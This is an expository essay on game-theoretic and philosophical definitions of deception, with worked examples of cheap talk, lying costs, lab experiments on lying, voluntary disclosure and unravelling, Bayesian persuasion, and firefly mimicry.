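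At 0.35, the engineer's message is damaging but not deceptive. It leaves the true figure possible, while "below 0.3" would have ruled it out. The definition treats all wrong figures alike, so a belief that the bridge needs 0.15 counts as no nearer to the truth than a belief that it needs 0.9. The council does care how far off a figure is, and Sobel allows that other definitions could take this into account. Sobel's later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, introduces a family of definitions and matches each to the kind of listener for whom deception and harm coincide.

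If we measure closeness by average distance, the engineer does deceive the council when the true figure is 0.35. After "above 0.3", the figures the council considers possible lie on average 0.30 from the truth, and after "below 0.3" they would lie 0.20 from it. But "below 0.3" would have been a lie, so by this measure she could have avoided deceiving the council only by lying to it. That seems a good reason to say that she damages the council without deceiving it.

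### Why not compare with the prior?

The accuracy test compares a message with the prior, whereas Sobel compares it with the other available messages. Suppose a bridge needs 0.5. With no advice, the council would have spent exactly that. The message "above 0.3" leads it to spend 0.65, so the advice leaves it worse off, as it does for every need between 0.3 and 0.575. But the only other message would have led it to spend 0.15, so it seems odd to blame the engineer for choosing the better of her two messages.

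Keeping quiet doesn't help her either. If the council took silence to mean nothing and spent 0.5, engineers whose bridges need between 0.225 and 0.475 would stay silent, because 0.5 suits them better than 0.15 or 0.65. The council would learn to read silence as a need of about 0.35 and would stop spending 0.5. Once people expect advice, silence is a message like any other, so the engineer can no longer leave the council's prior unchanged by saying nothing.

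Sobel's own objections concern listeners who are not playing an equilibrium. A council might assume that the bridge needs almost nothing, whatever the engineer says. If the prior is the baseline, every message she could send may then count as deceptive. On Sobel's definition she deceives nobody, because her choice of message makes no difference. He also proves that a sender with a finite number of messages can always avoid deceiving, which is a sensible requirement for a word we use to criticize people. A drawback of his baseline is that it can classify a partial truth that improves on the prior as deceptive, if the sender could have credibly revealed everything.

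### The same spending, with or without lies

The engineer in the bridge game doesn't have to use words in their ordinary sense. She could say "0.2" whenever the need is below 0.3 and "0.9" whenever it is above. A council that understood this would still spend 0.15 or 0.65. She would be lying almost every time, yet the council would believe and do the same things as before. Sobel shows that any informative outcome of a cheap-talk game can arise from a dishonest strategy, and that in Crawford and Sobel's game every equilibrium outcome can also arise from a truthful one. The engineer could be truthful by saying only whether the need is below or above 0.3, which the council will infer anyway.

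She can avoid deception as well, but whether she does depends on which unused phrases are available to her. Suppose she could also say "next to nothing", which the council would take to mean a need below 0.1 and answer by spending 0.05. An engineer whose bridge needs nothing wants the council to spend 0.1, which is equally far from 0.05 and the 0.15 it spends after hearing "below 0.3". Every other engineer prefers 0.15, so nobody has a reason to use the phrase. But in the tenth of cases where the need is below 0.1, the phrase would have brought the council closer to the truth, so the usual "below 0.3" counts as deceptive.

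If the council instead took "next to nothing" to mean "below 0.3", the deception would disappear, although nobody would say, believe or spend anything different in actual play. Sobel's proof that the game's outcomes don't require deception works by treating every unused message this way. The alternative-message test therefore depends on how listeners would interpret messages they never hear, which an observer can't learn from watching the game.

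In other games, relabelling the signals does not remove the deception. The competitive Ruth could have moved Leo's belief closer to the truth by squeezing the other fist, a signal that she and her friendly counterpart both use. This is true however the squeezes are labelled, so by this test she deceives him even in equilibrium.

### Exaggeration that everyone discounts

Many real advisers exaggerate in a predictable direction. Referees overstate candidates' abilities in letters of recommendation, and stock analysts inflate their recommendations when their firm has an underwriting relationship with the company. Cheap-talk models can't easily explain this, because in those models any word can mean anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The cost might be a fine after an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts, or a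 dislike of lying.

Suppose the engineer now has to give a figure, and her penalty for overstating is half the square of the overstatement. Suppose also that there is no upper limit on what a bridge can cost. In equilibrium she overstates every need by the same amount c, and the council subtracts c. If she raises her figure slightly, spending rises by the same amount. Spending is 0.1 below what she wants, so she gains 2 × 0.1 per unit, while her penalty rises by 2 × 0.5 × c per unit. These are equal when c = 0.2.

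An engineer whose bridge needs 0.5 therefore reports 0.7, and the council spends 0.5. Every report is a lie, but the council always works out the true figure. She loses 0.03 in all, of which 0.02 comes from lying. If she honestly reported 0.5, the council would take off its usual 0.2 and spend 0.3, and she would lose 0.09. The honest figure would mislead the council, so by Sobel's definition it would be deceptive here, while the lie is not. Her lie isn't deception by the other tests either, because she isn't trying to create a false belief, the council ends up closer to the truth than it began, and it is right about how she behaves.

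Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani proved in 2007 that if the scale has no top, exaggeration can reveal everything in this way, however small the cost of lying. In the bridge example the overstatement is 0.1 divided by the cost parameter, so halving the parameter doubles the overstatement. If the scale stops at 1, the engineer eventually runs out of larger figures to claim. Kartik shows that an equilibrium in which higher types make higher claims then cannot reveal everything. He focuses on equilibria in which low types reveal themselves through inflated reports and high types all claim the maximum.

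With the same costs, his conditions put the dividing line at about 0.76. Engineers whose needs fall below it overstate them by up to 0.2, and the council works out the true need. All the others report 1. The engineer still exaggerates, but a moderate cost of lying makes her reports much more informative. The council's average squared error is about 0.001, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk.

### Listeners who believe every word

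Suppose instead that lying carries no penalty, but some councils are credulous and spend whatever figure the engineer gives them. She can't tell which kind she is facing. Kartik points out that credulous listeners have much the same effect as a penalty for lying, because a huge exaggeration would make them spend even more than the engineer wants. Ottaviani and Squintani, and separately Ying Chen, built models of advice in which some listeners are credulous.

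If a share q of councils is credulous and the scale again has no top, the engineer overstates every need by 0.1/q. When one council in four is credulous, she adds 0.4. The other three subtract 0.4 and spend the right amount, while the credulous one overspends by 0.4, four times the excess she wants. When one in ten is credulous, she adds 1.0. Each credulous council overspends more when such councils are rarer, because the engineer has less reason to worry about overshooting with them. The average overspending across all councils stays at 0.1.

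The engineer now deceives one listener and informs another with the same sentence. The credulous council misunderstands how engineers report, so its beliefs are wrong on average, which satisfies the systematic-error test. The case also satisfies Sobel's test, because this council would have believed the honest figure and been right. The intention test is harder to apply. The engineer knows that some councils will believe her, but she inflates so heavily because the sceptical ones discount her figures. The credulous council's error is larger than she would like, and looks more like a side effect she accepts than a goal.

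### Penalizing lies or penalizing deception

If a statement can mislead without being false, or be false without misleading, it isn't obvious whether an organization should punish people for saying false things or for misleading others. The law does some of both, since American securities regulators can penalize a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while courts usually tie damages to a loss that the misstatement caused.

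In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) compare the two kinds of penalty in a setting where language is imperfect. In one of their examples, a job applicant knows her own ability and wants the employer to think highly of her. A literally truthful résumé would report her grades and past positions, which reflect her ability only roughly. A lying penalty grows with the square of the difference between her report and her actual record. A deception penalty grows with the square of the difference between the employer's estimate of her ability and what she knows it to be.

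The table applies their formulas to an applicant who knows her ability exactly. It assumes that ability and the error in her record each have a variance of 1. Uncertainty is the share of the original variance in ability that remains after the employer reads the report.

| Lying penalty | Deception penalty | Average exaggeration | Remaining uncertainty | Applicant's expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
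| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.77 | 0.4% | 1.89 |

Adding a deception penalty makes the report far more informative but also more exaggerated. The applicant now corrects for chance errors in her record, so the employer gives her report more weight, which increases her reward for inflating it. The employer subtracts the predictable part of the inflation, so the deception penalty doesn't discourage it. Raising the lying penalty from 1 to 4 makes the report less exaggerated but also less informative, because the report stays closer to the record, including its errors. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that both patterns hold generally in their model.

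As the lying penalty shrinks towards zero, the report becomes fully revealing, but the applicant's exaggeration and the penalties she incurs grow without limit. At exactly zero, the report no longer depends on her record, and the employer learns nothing in the kind of equilibrium considered here. Getting almost full information from her with the lowest expected penalties requires a very heavy deception penalty and a moderate lying penalty, which is 1 in this example. Her expected penalties then total about 1. Adding a penalty on reports that are both untrue and deceptive can reduce that total further.

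Bertomeu and Cheynel use the term "deception" more broadly than Sobel does. They count any gap between the employer's estimate and the applicant's, even if no other report would have narrowed it. Sobel thinks it is too broad to call every inaccurate belief a sign of deception. To penalize deception in his sense, an authority would also have to know how employers would have read the reports the applicant did not write.

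### Do people avoid lying, or avoid deceiving?

Laboratory evidence on lying usually comes from a game that the economist Uri Gneezy published in 2005. A receiver chooses between two options that pay both him and a sender, but only the sender knows the amounts. She tells him either "Option A will earn you more money than Option B" or the reverse, and he picks one without ever learning what the other would have paid. Option A is always better for him and Option B for her, so she lies if she tells him that B will earn him more.

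Gneezy also let other subjects choose between the options directly. Their choice took effect 80 per cent of the time, about as often as receivers followed messages. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, repeated the message game in Germany with 285 pairs, using the same amounts in euros instead of dollars. He also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to pick.

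| | Small gain, small harm | Small gain, large harm | Large gain, large harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A pays sender, receiver | 5, 6 | 5, 15 | 5, 15 |
| Option B pays sender, receiver | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 15, 5 |
| Chose B directly (Gneezy) | 66% | 42% | 90% |
| Lied (Gneezy) | 36% | 17% | 52% |
| Lied (Sutter) | 44% | 35% | 59% |
| Told the truth but expected B (Sutter) | 25% | 28% | 32% |

Far fewer of Gneezy's subjects lied to get option B than chose it when they didn't have to lie. They also lied less when the lie would cost the receiver more. Gneezy concluded that people weigh their gain against the harm. *Would I lie to you?* (Hurkens and Kartik, 2008) suggested more simply that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. If so, the harm affects how many people want option B, but not what share of them will lie for it. In Gneezy's three treatments, the rate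 of lying was 55, 40 and 58 per cent of the rate of choosing B directly. Hurkens and Kartik could not reject the simpler explanation with these data or their own.

Both accounts treat a true message as honest. Sutter's last row casts doubt on that, because between a quarter and a third of his senders told the truth while expecting the receiver to pick the other option. If those senders wanted to be disbelieved, then 67, 61 and 89 per cent of senders tried to deceive, many more than lied.

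Sutter had teams of two or three play the game and filmed the senders' discussions to find out their motives. About a quarter of the teams lied. Of the 52 that told the truth, 37 expected the receivers to choose B, and 34 of those 37 said that they would earn more because the receivers would not believe them. Only three told the truth just to avoid lying. Some teams noticed that the receivers might see through this, in which case they would earn more by lying after all, and so on without end. Every team that discussed this problem sent the true message.

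These senders meant to deceive by telling the truth and hoping that the receiver wouldn't believe it. Many must have failed, since 59 per cent of receiver teams and 72 per cent of individual receivers followed the message they got. The trick also works only with two options, because with a third, a receiver who distrusts the message still doesn't know which of the other two to choose.

A sender may expect to be disbelieved without wanting to be. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, therefore had senders play a second game in which the message itself decided the option. They classified about 40 per cent of the apparent deceptive truth-tellers as merely pessimistic. But they also found senders who seemed to have misreported their expectations to hide a selfish motive, including about 70 per cent of those who appeared to lie for the receiver's benefit. Overall,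 they estimated that 62.5 per cent of senders aimed to deceive, compared with 49.1 per cent by Sutter's method.

The method may still miss some deceivers. To get option B in the second game, a sender has to send the false message. A sender who wants B but refuses to state a falsehood would tell the truth in both games and look pessimistic, though she may have told the truth in the first game hoping that the receiver would disbelieve her.

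Researchers still dispute whether people dislike lying for its own sake. *Who never tells a lie* studies a game in which both players earn more if the receiver guesses a die roll wrongly, so a successful lie helps both. Many subjects told the truth anyway, but this may not show a pure aversion to lying, because the vast majority of them said they had expected the receiver not to follow their message. Two further experiments, designed to detect a pure aversion, found no evidence of one.

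*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Its subjects could earn more at the expense of a principal, who had designed the rules, by coordinating to mislead them. They chose the misleading action much less often when the wording made it an explicit lie. This change in wording had a larger effect than a rule change that added an "unanswered" option and relied on the players' self-interest. This suggests that the word "lie" deters people even when the money at stake is similar, though subjects may also have inferred from the explicit wording what the experimenter thought of the action.

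Aversion to deceiving is harder to observe, because it depends on what the sender thinks the receiver will believe. In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo see little evidence of it in the experimental literature, although many studies document aversion to lying.

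## The silent seller: withholding what one knows

Someone who dislikes lying may still be willing to say nothing. To isolate the effect of silence, economists study sellers who can prove what they know or keep quiet, but cannot lie. Suppose a woman is selling a used car that a garage has inspected. The garage's report scores the car's quality between 0 and 1, and every score is equally likely. She can show buyers the report or withhold it, but she can't forge one. Buyers compete for the car, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect, which is 0.5 if they learn nothing about its score.

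### Why silence gives her away

Suppose buyers at first infer nothing from silence and offer 0.5 for any car whose owner doesn't show a report. Owners of cars above 0.5 do better by showing their reports, so the remaining cars score between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. Buyers who notice this cut their offer to 0.25, and owners of cars between 0.25 and 0.5 then show their reports. Each further round of reasoning halves the offer, and after ten rounds fewer than one owner in a thousand still has a reason to stay silent.

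Economists call this unravelling, and it can't stop halfway. If buyers offer s for a car without a report, only owners of cars scoring below s stay silent. Those cars' average score is less than s, so the buyers are paying too much. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses this contradiction to prove that with any continuous spread of qualities, the only equilibrium is one in which the seller always discloses. In that equilibrium, a buyer who met a silent seller would have to assume the car was the worst possible, because otherwise owners of the worst cars would stop showing their reports. Bayes' rule doesn't require this assumption, since silence has probability zero when every seller discloses.

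The argument goes back to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's account of a sales encounter, buyers expect anything the salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Vagueness doesn't help him either, because buyers take "at least 0.3" to mean exactly 0.3.

After complete unravelling, buyers know every car's quality, so there is no deception by any of the four tests. But the argument assumes that proof costs nothing, that buyers know the seller has a report, that she wants everyone to think as highly of the car as possible, and that buyers can follow the reasoning. If any of these assumptions is false, she may be able to hide something.

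### A seller who may have nothing to show

In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that buyers know whether the seller has information. Suppose half of all sellers never had their cars inspected and cannot prove this. A silent seller may be hiding a bad report or may have no report at all.

Let T be the score below which a seller with a report keeps it in the drawer. Of 1,000 sellers, 500 have no report, and their cars average 0.5. Another 500T have a report and hide it, and their cars average T/2. The average quality of all the silent sellers' cars, and so the price that buyers pay for them, is

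(500 × 0.5 + 500T × T/2) / (500 + 500T) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

A seller whose car scores exactly T must get the same price whether she shows the report or not. Showing it brings her T, so

T = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T), which simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0

The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers who know that their cars are worth less than this stay silent, and buyers pay 0.41 for any car without a report.

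Buyers lose nothing by this on average, since the silent sellers' cars are worth the 0.41 they pay. The 500 sellers who have nothing to hide lose about 0.09 each, because their cars are worth 0.5 on average. The 207 who are hiding reports each get about 0.21 more than they would by showing them, and their total gain equals the other sellers' total loss.

If sellers hid more reports than this, silence would more often mean concealment, which would lower the price, but the hidden cars would also be better, which would raise it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that the second effect is stronger exactly when the cut-off is above the buyer's estimate after silence. In equilibrium the cut-off equals the estimate, and Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer showed in 2011 that no other pattern of disclosure would make the estimate lower. Buyers in Dye's model are therefore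 as sceptical of silence as the facts could justify.

Sellers can hide more when a larger share of them have no report. If that share is p, solving the same equation gives a cut-off of √p / (1 + √p).

| Sellers with no report | Cut-off, and price after silence | Sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers who are hiding a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
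| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

Even when only one seller in a hundred has no report, another nine can withhold theirs because buyers can't tell them apart from her. The cut-off never reaches 0.5, because a seller who knows her car is at least average always does better by proving it.

When some sellers always disclose what they know, buyers are also less suspicious of silence, so the other sellers can withhold more. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) considers company managers who apply a cut-off only some of the time and otherwise disclose everything. If half of the car sellers with reports always showed them, the cut-off for the others would rise to 0.45.

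In Dye's model, a seller who is more likely to have evidence discloses more of it. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) finds the reverse when people decide which evidence to pass on to their successors. As messages become more likely to get through, people disclose fewer kinds of evidence, because successors face a different kind of uncertainty about what their predecessors could have learned than in Dye's model.

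Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, applied Dye's idea to the stock market, where investors can't tell whether a quiet manager knows nothing or knows something bad. Smith suggests the idea fits biotechnology companies well, because outsiders don't know when clinical trial results will arrive. It fits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings.

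### Does she deceive the buyer?

Suppose the garage's report scores a car at 0.1 and the owner hides the report. Her silence moves the buyer's estimate from 0.50 to 0.41, which is nearer the truth. His probabilities also become more accurate, because her silence doubles the odds of a score of 0.1 against any score above the cut-off and leaves its odds against the other low scores unchanged. By the accuracy test she doesn't deceive him, although she gains 0.31 by staying silent.

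The alternative-message test gives the opposite answer, because the report would have moved the buyer's estimate all the way to 0.1. Sobel uses this kind of game as an example of deception in equilibrium and notes that partial disclosure may be the only equilibrium when the receiver isn't sure the sender is informed.

Buyers make no systematic error, since they are right about how sellers behave. The result of the intention test depends on its exact wording. The owner doesn't cause the buyer to overestimate the car, because his initial estimate was even higher. She does deliberately keep him from correcting it, which would be enough for Carson, who counts sustaining a false belief as deception. But the buyer knows that his estimate of 0.41 is an average and that there is a 29 per cent chance she is hiding a bad report, so he doesn't believe that the car is worth 0.41.

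Sobel's test seems too broad here, and a variation on the game makes this clearer. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia assumed that everyone knows the seller is informed but that disclosure is costly. If showing a report costs 0.1, owners of cars worth less than 0.2 stay silent and buyers pay them 0.1. An owner whose car is worth 0.15 could prove it, but this would raise her price by only 0.05 and cost her 0.1. She stays silent, and the buyer undervalues her car. By Sobel's test she has deceived him, though the only effect on him is that he gets a car worth more than he paid.

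The case against silence is stronger where sellers have a duty to speak. Sobel notes that the Federal Trade Commission's policy explicitly recognizes that omitting information may be deceptive. Suppose garages issue only failure notices for cars that score below 0.2, and the law requires owners to show them. If nearly everyone obeys, cars without a notice are worth about 0.6 on average. An owner who hides a notice for a car worth 0.1 raises the buyer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. Her silence is a false signal, and she meets both the accuracy test and Sobel's. Whether hiding a notice is withholding or false signalling therefore depends on what buyers in that market have reason to expect.

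Silence can also hide good news, if the seller has more than one audience. A company with a monopoly may want investors, but not potential competitors, to know that demand is strong. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, the company discloses everything if a competitor would probably enter the market anyway, either because the competitor is already optimistic or because entry is cheap. If the competitor is pessimistic or entry is expensive, the company may keep quiet, so investors can't simply read its silence as bad news.

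### Do people read silence as bad news?

The unravelling argument depends on buyers drawing a conclusion from a seller's silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this. A sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. He earned more the closer his guess was to the number, and the sender earned more the higher his guess was.

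A receiver who infers nothing from silence should guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 would then reveal it, leaving 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. Once receivers guess 2, a sender with a 3 should reveal it too. The average then falls to 1.5, so a sender with a 2 should also reveal it. In equilibrium, only a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain from revealing it.

In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence without repeated feedback on their guesses. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Receivers' guesses were strongly related to their stated beliefs, which suggests they misjudged what silence meant rather than simply guessing carelessly. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

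Withholding in this experiment therefore meets the systematic-error test. The senders' beliefs also suggest that many of them knew they were profiting from the receivers' trust. The accuracy test can miss this completely. If a receiver ignores silence and guesses 3 when the number is 1, the sender's silence hasn't changed his probabilities, so by that test she has done nothing to him. But every sender with a 1 or a 2 does best to stay silent against receivers like him, and he would guess 1.5 too high on average.

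Experience seems to help players, but only to a limited extent. In laboratory auctions that Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey ran in 1989, behaviour moved towards the unravelling prediction as players gained experience. In 2020 Ying Xue Li and Burkhard Schipper reported fairly sophisticated reasoning in a similar game, but players who had learned to unravel the game with two levels of quality had trouble doing so with four.

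Forcing people to disclose doesn't always solve the problem either. In a later experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them.

Evidence from real markets also suggests that buyers infer too little from a seller's silence. Film distributors sometimes keep a film from critics until it opens, usually because it isn't very good. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported in 2012 that these films earned 10 to 30 per cent more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance. Filmgoers also tended to be disappointed by them. In a 2000 study, Alan Mathios examined salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. Low-fat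 dressings already listed their fat content, while most of the others did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that some shoppers had not inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat.

Managers, however, issue more unfavorable forecasts than models of voluntary disclosure predict, according to a study by Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma that Smith cites. Managers may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet, or want investors to think of them as forthcoming. A model in which the seller cares only about today's price leaves out both motives.

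### The prosecutor who designs the evidence

The car seller decides what to reveal after she has read the report. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed a sender who decides in advance what kind of evidence to produce and can't hide or alter the result. They called this Bayesian persuasion.

In their example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and will convict if the probability of guilt is at least one half. A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order or what to ask witnesses, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

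With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" report. The judge puts the probability of guilt for each of them at one half and convicts all 60. The other 40 get an "innocent" report, and the judge acquits them, certain of their innocence.

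No investigation could produce more convictions, because the judge's posteriors have to average to the prior of 0.3. If each conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, the share of defendants convicted can't be more than 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. The judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she makes no mistake in reasoning. She gains nothing from the evidence, because she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted them all.

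The prosecutor gets 60 convictions because she commits to the design of the investigation before she knows who is guilty. If she already knew and could only assert it, she would call every defendant guilty, the judge would ignore her, and there would be no convictions. If she could prove what she knew but not lie, she would prove guilt in 30 cases, the judge would read her silence in the others as a sign of innocence, and there would be 30 convictions.

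In 2022, Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego tested in the laboratory how commitment and verifiability affect what senders reveal. In theory, the power to commit makes senders reveal more when their messages can't be verified and less when they can. Subjects responded in the predicted directions, but some senders behaved as though commitment made no difference, so they revealed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't.

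For each of the 30 innocent people whom the judge convicts, the report raises the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 and benefits the prosecutor, so it meets the accuracy test. Sobel's test is harder to apply, because it compares the messages a sender could have sent once she knew the truth. An "innocent" report would have been more accurate, but the prosecutor can't choose the report after seeing the facts and could only have chosen a different investigation.

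She can't mean to mislead the judge about a particular innocent defendant either, since she doesn't yet know who is innocent. But she chooses an investigation that she knows will cast suspicion on 30 innocent people, and that suspicion wins her the extra convictions. If a shift in probabilities counts as a false belief, her choice comes close to meeting the intention test. She clearly doesn't meet the systematic-error test, because half of the people with "guilty" reports are guilty, as the judge thinks.

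### Hiding or misinforming?

*Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) sorts a sender's policies in Bayesian persuasion partly by whether they use chance. In "truthful information hiding", each state always produces one particular message, but some states share a message. The bridge engineer did this when she said only "above 0.3". In a "misinformation policy", the sender chooses at random between messages in some state, and at least one of those messages can also come from a different state. Randomizing between messages that only one state produces doesn't count, because it creates no confusion. The prosecutor's investigation is a misinformation policy, since a guilty defendant always gets the report "guilty" and an innocent one may get either report.

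Kazıklı and colleagues work out when each kind of policy is best for the sender, mainly for a receiver who only wants to identify the state. With two states, one more likely than the other, a sender who never wants the receiver to be mistaken reveals everything. A sender like the prosecutor, who wants the less likely verdict whatever the truth, randomizes so that one message leaves the receiver exactly undecided. A defence lawyer with the same powers would choose an investigation that revealed nothing, since the judge acquits without evidence. Revealing nothing is also best for the sender in any zero-sum game of this kind.

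There is a good argument for distinguishing the two policies. If a state always produces the same message, Bayes' rule reduces to

μ(θ | m) = P(θ) / P(m)

Truthful hiding can't lower the probability of the true state θ below its prior, P(θ), but a randomized policy can. For example, a "guilty" report lowers an innocent defendant's probability of innocence from 0.7 to 0.5. The word "misinformation" therefore refers to a real difference between the two, roughly the one that the accuracy test measures.

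But the classification depends on how one describes the states. Suppose the prosecutor replaces chance with a rule under which the investigation reports "guilty" for everyone who is guilty and for innocent people born on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. If births are spread evenly across the week, and a defendant's day of birth is unrelated to guilt and unknown to the judge, three in seven innocent defendants still get a "guilty" report. The judge's beliefs and the number of convictions stay the same. Yet guilt and day of birth together now determine the message, so if the states are combinations of the two, the policy has become truthful hiding.

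One could reasonably reply that only guilt should define the states, because only guilt matters to the judge. The birthday rule is then a misinformation policy again. But it counts as one because some innocent people get the same report as the guilty while others don't, whether the prosecutor selects them by chance or by some other rule.

The label also fits poorly because the sender announces the policy and sticks to it. Kazıklı and colleagues write that the randomizing sender gives "corrupted information" that misleads the receiver, and they connect such policies with misinformation on social media. But people who spread false stories online don't usually disclose how often their stories are false, whereas the judge knows the investigation's error rate and allows for it correctly. The prosecutor doesn't have to lie to her either. If the announced policy determines what a "guilty" report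 means, the report means that the defendant is guilty with probability one half, and this is true of the defendants reported guilty as a group.

The case would be different if the prosecutor announced this investigation but secretly ran another. Suppose the one she ran gave a "guilty" report on six in seven innocent defendants instead of three in seven. The judge would then convict 90 of every 100 defendants, believing that half of those convicted were guilty when only a third were. The prosecutor would meet the systematic-error test, and "misinformation" would be the right word for what she did.

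## The firefly that copies a mating signal

Biologists treat one firefly as a standard example of a deceiver, though an insect probably can't mean to mislead as a prosecutor or car seller can. Females of the genus *Photinus* flash to attract males of their own species. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy the flash and eat the *Photinus* males that come to it. The entomologist James Lloyd described this "aggressive mimicry" in 1975 and called the predators femmes fatales.

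In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack Davis assigns simple probabilities to a fictional version of the story. A male is about to explore a new area, which holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. If 600 males each explore one area, we would expect 200 areas to hold a mate, 100 to hold a predator, and 300 to hold nothing of interest.

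At first only mates flash, so a male can be certain that a flash comes from a mate. Then predators start flashing too, and of every 300 flashes, 200 come from mates and 100 from predators. Naive males still respond as if every flash came from a mate, but over many generations males adapt to the new odds.

| | Before a flash | Naive male, after a flash | Adapted male, after a flash |
|---|---|---|---|
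| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

When a predator flashes, the naive male's probability that the flash comes from a predator falls from 1/6 to zero, but the adapted male's rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The adapted male still flies towards the flash, even though it has given him better evidence of the danger.

Flying toward a flash can be the male's best choice. Suppose that a mate is worth 10 to him, being eaten is worth −12, and any flight is worth −2. Without a flash, flying into the area is worth 10/3 − 12/6 − 2, or about −0.67, so he should stay away. After a flash, it is worth 20/3 − 12/3 − 2, or about +0.67, so he should go. Mates and predators both do better by flashing than by staying dark, so this is an equilibrium. A naive male expects a gain of 8 and also goes. The adapted male assigns different odds but still flies to the flash, so the predators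 eat as well as before.

### A ball under three cups

In his 2010 book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms defined deception without mentioning minds, because he wanted a theory that would cover even bacteria. For Skyrms, a signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. These probabilities don't have to be anyone's beliefs. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. As Fallis and Lewis read him, Skyrms measures the sender's gain and the receiver's loss against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth.

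By this definition, the predator deceives even the adapted male. Her flash raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is no mate, and she gets a meal she would have missed if he had known what she was. A real mate's flash is misinformation too, because it raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. But the mate isn't deceiving him, since he would have come even if he had known the truth.

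Fallis and Lewis use a simpler case to show why it seems wrong to call her flash misinformation. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. You have learned something. But one of the other two cups is also empty, and its probability has gone up, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation. The same happens whenever evidence rules out one false possibility and leaves another open.

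Skyrms's definition can also count both a clue and a later clue that reverses its effect as misleading. Suppose the ball is under the first of three cups, and a clue changes your probabilities from 1/3 for each cup to 2/5 for the first, 2/5 for the second and 1/5 for the third. The clue misleads you because it raises the probability of the second cup, which is empty. A later clue that returns you to 1/3 for each cup also misleads you, because it raises the probability of the third cup, which is empty too.

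Skyrms argued against Kant that universal deception is possible in equilibrium. His example was a variant of the mating game in which terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females signal to males. Fallis and Lewis reply that every signal in this example only rules out a false state, as the empty cup does, so none misleads anyone.

They keep Skyrms's general idea but say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. This is the accuracy test in its repaired form. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier rule, takes the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the results. When a predator is present, the score before any flash is

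(1/3)² + (5/6)² + (1/2)² = 1.06

After the flash, the naive male scores 2.00 and the adapted male scores 0.89, where lower is better. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability each male assigns to the true state, so it gives the same ranking.

Fallis and Lewis accept that the predators deceived males when the mimicry was new but do not at equilibrium. By then, a male who sees the flash can rule out only an empty area, and the odds between mate and predator stay at two to one. Fallis and Lewis call the predator sneaky, but say she is keeping the male in the dark rather than deceiving him. Skyrms had written, "I would say that this qualifies as deception, wouldn't you?" and thought the point too obvious to argue for.

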